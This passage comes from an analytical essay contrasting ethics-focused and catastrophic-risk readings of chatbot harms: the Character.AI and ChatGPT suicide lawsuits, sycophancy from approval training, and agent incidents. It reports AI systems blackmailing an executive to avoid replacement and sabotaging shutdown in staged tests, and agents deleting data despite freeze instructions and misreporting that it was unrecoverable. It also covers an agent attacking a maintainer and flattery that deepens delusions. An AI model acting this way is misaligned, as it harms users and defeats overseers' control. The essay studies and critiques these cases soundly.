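Character.AI argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service, and that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Strict product liability helps plaintiffs because they have to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned ideas the characters expressed. On free speech, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". Tech Justice Law says she concluded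 that the output isn't speech, which is stronger than what she wrote.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought she was wrong on both points. He argued in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it tells people. He also argued that governments could not constitutionally require age checks online, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which weakens that last argument.

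Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could resolve the disagreement. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. The terms are secret, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. The earlier order decided what Garcia was entitled to try to prove, and the claim that the app caused her son's death remains an allegation.

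### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, started using ChatGPT for homework in 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Tech Justice Law (2025), which announced the suit, said that the chatbot had "ingratiated itself" into his life over several months, then encouraged and assisted him in planning his death. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines argued that a trusted person might have responded with concern and told him to get professional help.

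They wrote that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" because OpenAI had designed it to validate whatever Adam expressed, according to Courthouse News. On the day they sued, OpenAI conceded in a blog post that its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", a statement that ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* also quotes. OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken over long ones. The two communities have much the same disagreement about whether the chatbot did what its makers wanted.

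The Raines also argued that OpenAI could have intervened. They said its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody ended the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the parents pointing out that OpenAI's systems do block requests for copyrighted material. In court, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated the company's terms of use by getting around its protections.

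By October 2026 Tech Justice Law had filed about 16 complaints against OpenAI with other lawyers, and California's courts had grouped many of them into one proceeding. Some concern delusions. In a suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October eight state attorneys general also sued, mainly alleging that OpenAI had made false claims about safety. Their complaints combine the concerns of both communities. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints cover both sycophancy and "rogue" agents, citing the Hugging Face breach.

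### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Nobody has to want it for it to appear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the step that Microsoft may have skipped with Sydney, people usually choose between two answers to the same message. Developers use the choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the standard version, the scores predict the choices like this:

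probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when two answers are equally accurate, people pick the one that agrees with them 60% of the time. Agreement then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to an answer's score. If people recognise accuracy well enough to pick the more accurate of two equally agreeable answers 70% of the time, accuracy adds about 0.85 points, so an accurate answer that disagrees with them will still score higher than an inaccurate one that agrees.

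But some things are hard for a user to judge, such as whether their new theory of physics is any good or whether their family has let them down. On these questions, people might pick the more accurate answer only 55% of the time. Accuracy would then be worth 0.20 points, and the flattering but mistaken answer would score about 0.20 points higher than the accurate one.

With that lead, people would choose the flattering answer only 55% of the time, but the lead grows when the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. A common version of this training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^((difference in score)/β). The developer chooses β, which limits how far the chatbot can drift from the model it started as. If β is 0.1 and the two answers began with even odds, the chatbot will end up giving the flattering one about 89% of the time.

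Real preferences are messier than this, but good evidence supports the main assumption. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Cheng and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

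On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not cover sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it.

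Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, so it cannot have contributed to his death, although people often mention the two together. His parents' claim is about the earlier version of GPT-4o. Approval training also doesn't fully explain Sewell's case. A character that asks a boy to be faithful is playing a romantic role, and a model can learn that role from fiction without being trained on user ratings.

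### A defective product or a failure of control

The ethics-focused reading starts with companies' commercial choices. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that companies had designed chatbots to seem human and keep children dependent on them. She also worried that a chatbot's memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". According to her complaint, Character.AI's characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed the moving dots that suggest someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and up.

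Gebru, Mitchell and Bender had warned that people would infer a mind behind fluent text, and Garcia's lawyers quoted their paper as evidence that Google knew of the danger. Conway repeated the quotation in her order. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, said the ruling would let a grieving mother hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product". This language avoids anthropomorphism because it treats the chatbot as something a company made and sold, without requiring anyone to decide what the chatbot wanted.

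Outside research supports part of this reading. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (no relation to the founder) and two colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In more than a third of cases, the chatbot answered the goodbye with guilt, a hook or a similar tactic to keep the person talking. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One app, designed for wellbeing, didn't do this at all, so the behaviour is avoidable.

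Catastrophic-risk writers saw a failure of control in the same chatbots. Soares told the Guardian in September 2025 that OpenAI had not intended what ChatGPT did to Adam. He thought the case showed an early form of a problem that would become catastrophic in smarter systems. In his view, developers grow a model through training and can't simply write its aims into it. He has also pointed out that a chatbot can explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourage them, which suggests that training has taught it to state the rule but not to follow it.

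Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose weekly reviews of AI news are popular in this community, was more concerned with OpenAI's conduct. In *GPT-4o Is an Absurd Sycophant* and a later post-mortem, he blamed the company for optimising for users' immediate approval and for overruling its testers. Much of this criticism could appear in one of the lawsuits.

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on LessWrong in September 2025, draws on Reddit posts she collected from people whose chatbots, mostly running GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas that talked about spirals and recursion. Some users published manifestos for AI rights or shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chats. Lopez called the personas parasitic because they got people to spread them, and compared them to biological parasites, which don't need a plan. The posts show that the phenomenon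 exists, but they are self-selected, so they can't show how common it is. It's also hard to know how many of these users came to harm.

| Question | Garcia and Tech Justice Law | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Chatbots manipulated children, some of whom died | Models act in ways their makers did not intend |
| What caused it? | Human-like design, released to win users without proper safeguards | Training methods that cannot reliably instil an aim |
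| What is the moral judgement? | Companies knew the risks and sold the product to children anyway | Companies should not race to build smarter systems they cannot control |
| What is the remedy? | Damages, safer design and protection for minors | An international ban on progress towards superintelligence |

Some groups do not fit neatly into either community. Encode, a youth organisation that had co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, joined two other youth groups in filing a brief on the First Amendment question in Garcia's case (Grigic, *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*).

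### How common the harm is

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

OpenAI's figures show how many people in crisis are talking to ChatGPT, not how many it made worse, though people often cite them as a count of its victims. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and the World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are seriously ill. The number of users in crisis is still a strong reason to care how the chatbot answers them.

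Psychiatrists in Denmark came closer to measuring that. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients, about 0.07%, whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often reinforcing delusions. The true share is probably higher, because a record would mention a chatbot only if the subject came up and a clinician wrote it down. The search also ended in mid-2025, when fewer people were using chatbots. A note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't establish that the patient would have been well without it. Some patients in the same records had used chatbots for company or support.

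The largest controlled study is about milder effects. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about (Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). At the end, people who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. But the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

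Deaths are much rarer and harder to count. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents and found only two suicides in which a chatbot was a suspected cause, compared with more than 50 incidents involving robots and self-driving cars. Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI came after his search. He was particularly concerned about systems that influence people psychologically, because researchers understand them less well than systems that make life-or-death decisions directly.

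On this evidence, any one user's risk of severe harm seems low, but a product this popular can still severely harm thousands of people. Neither community has a reliable estimate of how many people have died or developed psychosis because of chatbots. The ethics-focused argument depends less on such an estimate, since a company can be liable for a single death. Showing that chatbots are causing a mental health epidemic would take much better data than anyone has.

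### Behaviour that nobody chose

The phrase "exactly as designed" implies more intent than the evidence supports. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to help a teenager plan his death, and it is hard to believe anyone designed Lopez's spiral personas. A reader who knew of these events only from the lawsuits might conclude that better motives would fix the problem. Goldman, who belongs to neither community, remarked that current generative models tend to tell people what they want to hear. If so, even a well-meaning company will have to work against that tendency, and may not succeed.

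Still, the ethics-focused reading accounts for unintended behaviour better than its rhetoric suggests, because strict product liability doesn't require intent. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes even if it meant them to work, and Garcia could have won her design claims without proving that anyone at Character.AI meant to harm her son.

Companies' decisions also affect chatbot behaviour that they don't choose directly. OpenAI chose to train on thumbs-up ratings and to trust users over testers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that the version it released had won an internal comparison partly because people were more likely to return to it each day. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that the Raines' lawyers expected to prove that the company had rushed the chatbot to market to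 make billions. That is still an allegation, but the internal comparison makes it more plausible that commercial pressure affected what OpenAI noticed. It is hard to blame only the science of alignment for a decision that some of the company's own testers had questioned.

Later models weaken the strongest catastrophic-risk reading, that companies cannot instil the behaviour they want. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians reviewing difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm had found 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Developers evidently have some control over this behaviour once they measure it, but not enough to prevent it, since GPT-5 still gave about half as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o. Soares would add that developers can measure only the failures they have thought of, which was OpenAI's problem in April 2025.

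### Remedies that were already available

The ban on superintelligence that Soares proposes would not have helped Adam, because it would have left GPT-4o on sale. OpenAI could have stopped flagged conversations, alerted someone or restricted what it offered to minors, all without a breakthrough in alignment. A parent could reasonably object to hearing that a child's death matters as the "seed" of something worse. Soares was answering a different question from the one the Raines asked, and there is nothing wrong with learning about future systems from present ones. But treating these deaths mainly as a warning about superintelligence leaves out most of what could have prevented them.

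The charge is less fair to others in his community. In July 2025, after LessWrong's moderators had noticed a stream of posts from people who believed their chatbot had become conscious, Justis Mills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* for the site, explaining why the experience is so convincing and what to do about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, analysed the conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Adler ran safety classifiers that OpenAI had helped to build on a sample of the chatbot's messages, and the classifiers flagged more than 85% of the sample for unwavering agreement. He made two recommendations that a system-safety engineer at AI Now could also have made, that companies actually use such tools and that they encourage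 people to start new chats before a conversation becomes very long.

Companies eventually adopted some of these measures. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI announced the next month that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Several American states have since passed laws on companion chatbots. Nolan reported that the families' lawyers worried about how Character.AI would enforce its ban and how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

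Adults were attached to chatbots too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that could have been several hundred thousand people. Some users protested under the slogan "keep4o" and described losing a friend or partner. An earlier study that Tuovinen cites found that people can grieve intensely after losing an AI companion.

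In the ethics-focused reading, the protests show how dependent people can become on something a company can withdraw at any time. A reader of Lopez would worry more that a model without any plan to survive had gained thousands of people who campaigned against its removal. Both concerns seem reasonable, and the second does not require the model to have wanted anything. But companies have long faced protests when they discontinue products people love, and OpenAI still removed this one.

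### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, several states, including Oregon, warned the court about the company's safety and privacy practices (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The sale would include the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them held by minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

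Many users had confided in "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company had given some users risk scores, which would be sold with the chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's privacy policy had told users it did not sell personal information for money, and that the states complained that nothing in the proposed deal would limit what a buyer did with the data. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

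Garcia had raised the same concern a year earlier, when she warned senators about psychiatric profiles of children. Soares's reading gave no reason to anticipate it, because the models did nothing unintended. People told a chatbot their secrets because it seemed to care, and creditors could then ask a court to sell those secrets as an asset.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm created in November and backed by a New York investment company, had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that it was selling to a "data buyer", saying the new owner would keep the service running and needed the chats so that people could keep using their accounts. It also promised not to transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. That promise answers the states'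 worst fear, provided the company knows which users are children. Adults' conversations with "therapist" chatbots will still go to the buyer if the bankruptcy court approves the deal. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

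## Agents that deleted data, staged blackmail and attacked a critic, 2025 to early 2026

Character.AI's chatbots could affect people only through what they wrote, but an AI agent can also take actions. A developer connects a language model to tools, such as an email account or a computer's command line, and gives it a goal. The model writes the next step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then writes another step. This loop can run unsupervised for hours. The damage an agent can do depends on the model and on what people have given it access to. The catastrophic-risk community has written mostly about the model, while the ethics-focused community has written mostly about the access people give it.

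### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had resorted to blackmail in a staged test. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described a larger series of experiments on 16 models from several developers. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, had collected Sydney's threats on LessWrong two years earlier.

In the main scenario, the model plays "Alex", an agent that monitors email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. Its instructions make serving American interests its primary goal. It then reads that the company is adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex that afternoon and install a replacement with the opposite goal. It also reads that Johnson is having an affair. Other emails rule out alternatives to blackmail: colleagues have already failed to change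 Johnson's mind, the chief executive is unreachable, and Johnson's possible successors agree with him.

The researchers then tested the two pressures on the model separately. In one version, they tested only the threat of replacement by assigning no goal and saying the replacement would have the same priorities. Another scenario kept the goal conflict but removed the threat, and a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked it for confidential defence blueprints. The table gives results for seven of the models, as a percentage of 100 runs.

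| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

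The second column is more informative than the 96% that most news reports led with. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Johnson unless it had an assigned goal, so it may have been following its instructions too zealously. That explanation doesn't work for Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed him in 86% of runs without an assigned goal. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate in the main scenario fell from 96% but was still 37%.

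Anthropic openly described the scenarios as artificial. Its researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They had also put many important facts side by side, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model uses the affair because details in a story are usually there for a reason. In a version that Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave Johnson to die, and most of the models tested did so in at least some runs. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use and didn't expect it to be common.

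In another test, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation. In about 107 of 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed Johnson in 55% of those. In the 324 runs where it wrote that it was in a test, it blackmailed him 6.5% of the time. This suggests that obviously artificial tests could understate the danger. But Anthropic acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces its answer. This also weakens Anthropic's claim that the blackmail came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", because the evidence for it was mostly the models' written reasoning.

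### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was trying out "vibe coding" with an agent from the company Replit, describing an app in plain language and having the agent write it. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, after nine days the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had told it to stop making changes, including eleven times in capital letters. It then told him he could not recover the data.

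That was false, and Lemkin restored the data himself. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), still describes the loss as permanent.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, which he had been using for nine days, it wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results and, as Fortune (2025) reported, that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". A language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so this confession deserves no more trust than the agent's statement about the backup. Reporters still liked the confession, and SFist put the panic in its headline, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

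SaaStr's own account includes more ordinary causes. Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so its false statement may have been a guess. The "freeze" was only an instruction in a conversation, and Replit's software had no way to enforce it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Within days the company began separating test databases from live ones, gave the agent the missing documentation, and announced a mode for planning without changing anything. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin and noted that Replit's documentation already explained how to undo changes. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

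### Two OpenClaw agents in February 2026

OpenClaw is a free program that lets people run an agent on their own computer and connect it to their accounts. It spread quickly in early 2026. One user set up an agent called MJ Rathbun, which offered code to open-source projects. One of these was matplotlib, a chart-drawing library that is downloaded about 130 million times a month.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, turned down the agent's code. In a passage reprinted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explained that the project requires a human who understands any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. It later posted an apology, but Willison (2026) doubted that the agent's owner was watching.

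In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two explanations for the attack. A person might have ordered it, or told the agent in advance to retaliate. Or the behaviour might have emerged from the agent's "soul" file, which describes its personality and can be edited by both the owner and the agent. OpenClaw's default version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, which an agent could arguably follow by publishing an indignant blog post.

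In a later post, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was running the account, but its owner could still have prompted the attack with a single message. An anonymous person then came forward as the operator and denied ordering the attack. The soul file this person shared included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. A later Actuarial Review interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, left open the possibility that someone had steered the agent part of the time.

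Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The technology magazine Ars Technica later retracted an article about the incident because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him.

In the second case, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

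Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that her inbox was large enough to make the agent compress its record of the task, and that her instruction to ask first was lost in the process. Agents compress their records on long tasks because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt. The agent wrote afterwards that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise could also be lost in compression.

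### Misaligned models or too much access

Many catastrophic-risk writers saw the blackmail results as an early view of rogue AI. Peter Salib, a law professor who works on AI risk, argued this in Lawfare in July 2025, though he noted that the models misbehaved when they had reason to think ethical options would fail. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, told Fortune (2025) that the problem would become more prominent as agents spread, and that even companies like Anthropic were "constantly trying to beat OpenAI and release the newest model". Eight months later, an agent attacked Shambaugh, who was in its way. Shambaugh, who belongs to neither community, connected the attack to the blackmail tests and called it a first case of misaligned behaviour "in the wild". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

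This reading fits Shambaugh's case best. He was an obstacle to the agent's goal, and it targeted his reputation, much as the models in the tests had targeted Johnson's. It fits the two deletions less well. Nobody threatened to replace Replit's agent, and Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction rather than chosen to ignore it. Both deletions count as misalignment if the word covers any means that developers didn't intend, but they are weak evidence that models pursue goals of their own.

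Ethics-focused writers had warned about agents before these incidents. In February 2025 Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as they hand over control. A month later Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that an agent booking concert tickets would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. Fortune (2026), reporting from a trade fair where Kate Crawford spoke, used the incident with Yue's inbox to discuss "accountability laundering", in which people let software take the blame for human decisions.

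| Question | Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Models may choose harmful means when something threatens their goals | People lose control over systems that act for them |
| What caused it? | Current safety training does not reliably prevent it | Developers choose to build more autonomous systems |
| What is the moral judgement? | Developers should look for such behaviour and disclose it | Autonomy is not worth the risk to people's safety and privacy |
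| What is the remedy? | Research, monitoring and human approval of irreversible actions | Agents that people can oversee and override |

The measure under either heading in the last row could have saved Lemkin's database. Anthropic also advised companies to compare what an agent can read with what the people it deals with need to know, which is close to Whittaker's concern about access.

The ethics-focused reading explains the deletions well. Replit's main repair was to restrict the agent's access, which didn't require a better-aligned model. The reading fits MJ Rathbun less well. That agent needed little more than a GitHub account and a blog to attack Shambaugh, and this seems a reasonable level of access for an agent that contributes code. There was also no obvious company to hold responsible, because OpenClaw is free software and the AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the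 underlying language model as unknown. Shambaugh proposed making agents identifiable and their operators liable, which would suit Gebru better than a pause on training.

The complaint about language is a fair criticism of the headlines. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR had objected to descriptions that shift responsibility from builders to their machines, and calling an agent "panicking" is a good example. But Masad said the deletion should never have been possible and changed the product, rather than using the word as an excuse.

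### What was wrong with the experiments

The most thorough criticism of tests like Anthropic's came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies serious risks from advanced models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously, and they did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely.

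They drew a comparison with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised the animals like children collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs, and funding for the field then collapsed.

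Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming relied too much on similar anecdotes. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Several studies also lacked a useful control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. When it did, they presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities in tests, but they hadn't ruled out that the model was just following instructions.

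In other experiments, researchers led the model towards the result by assigning it a goal, sometimes adding that nothing else mattered, and leaving an unethical path as the way to reach it. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then informed that another was better, might waver between them. That would not seem like a threat to humanity, but the conflict has the same structure as a test in which a model has to finish its task and also allow itself to be shut down. They made a related complaint that the blackmail study showed models could produce the behaviour but gave little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

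Finally, they objected to mentalistic language, a form of anthropomorphism, such as the word "pretending", which one Anthropic paper used 137 times. They argued that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly tells the audience nothing about what he would do offstage.

Benj Edwards made a similar argument in Ars Technica that August. If a self-propelled lawnmower runs over someone's foot, he wrote, people blame its engineering and don't say it decided to hurt anyone. He thought the more immediate danger was that companies would put poorly understood systems into important roles. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applied the criticism to Geoffrey Hinton, who had told an audience in London that a chatbot copied itself to another server because it really didn't want to be shut down. Hinton was describing the Apollo Research test, and Quanta pointed out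 that a human had given the chatbot its goal.

### Replies and better experiments

Some of this criticism applies less to the blackmail study than to related studies. Anthropic included a control condition, and Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson even without an assigned goal, which instruction-following can't easily explain. A result that recurs in 86 of 100 runs is also not an anecdote. The scenario's leading setup is still a problem, though, because all 100 runs used it.

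Catastrophic-risk researchers often reply that one example is enough to show that something can happen. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the analogy of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. Only a pattern of such calls can distinguish cheating from a mistake. They also argue that high stakes don't justify accepting weaker evidence, because exaggerated claims would discredit the field. Their argument seems right about what researchers should claim, but it's less persuasive as a reason to delay easy precautions, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes anything.

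Another reply is that a model can do harm while following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues consider this a lesser risk because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That reassures whoever gives the instructions, but Shambaugh did not instruct the agent and had no way to find the person who did.

Later experiments addressed several of the objections. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a catastrophic-risk non-profit, had reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. This finding, from within the AI safety field, supported the critics. Palisade then tested many more wordings and models. Some models still interfered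 despite an explicit instruction not to, in one case 97% of the time, but small changes in wording could change the rate greatly.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, in more than 180 test environments, before and after training meant to prevent such actions. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that making the model more aware of being tested reduced its covert behaviour, and making it less aware increased it. Anthropic had shown only a correlation. This study had the comparisons and the variety of scenarios that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, although the researchers still built the environments to tempt the model and called the behaviour scheming.

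### Why nobody knows the rate

A staged test shows what a model can do under conditions the researchers chose, so the 96% blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a real employer. A test that finds no misbehavior can also miss it. If a model misbehaved in 3% of ordinary runs, a set of 100 would still show no misbehavior about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Even a far smaller rate would matter for an agent that people run millions of times.

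A field report shows that something happened once, with real consequences, but usually leaves the cause uncertain. Nobody could rerun Shambaugh's case with a gentler soul file to see whether the agent would still have attacked him. Reports are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to post about an agent that deletes their data than one that tidies their inbox. If, hypothetically, agents destroyed data in one session out of 100,000, ten million sessions would produce about 100 losses. Newspapers might cover three of them, but they might also cover three if the rate were ten times higher, so the number of news stories is a poor guide to the rate.

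The blackmail tests make it more believable that MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh without being told to, and the attack makes the tests seem less fanciful. But estimating how often agents do such things would require records of ordinary use, like those OpenAI used to estimate how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. Replit could probably count its agent's destructive commands this way, because the agent runs on the company's own platform. OpenClaw runs on its users' computers, so no one has the records to count.

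## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit two uses, which became known as its red lines: mass domestic surveillance, and fully autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

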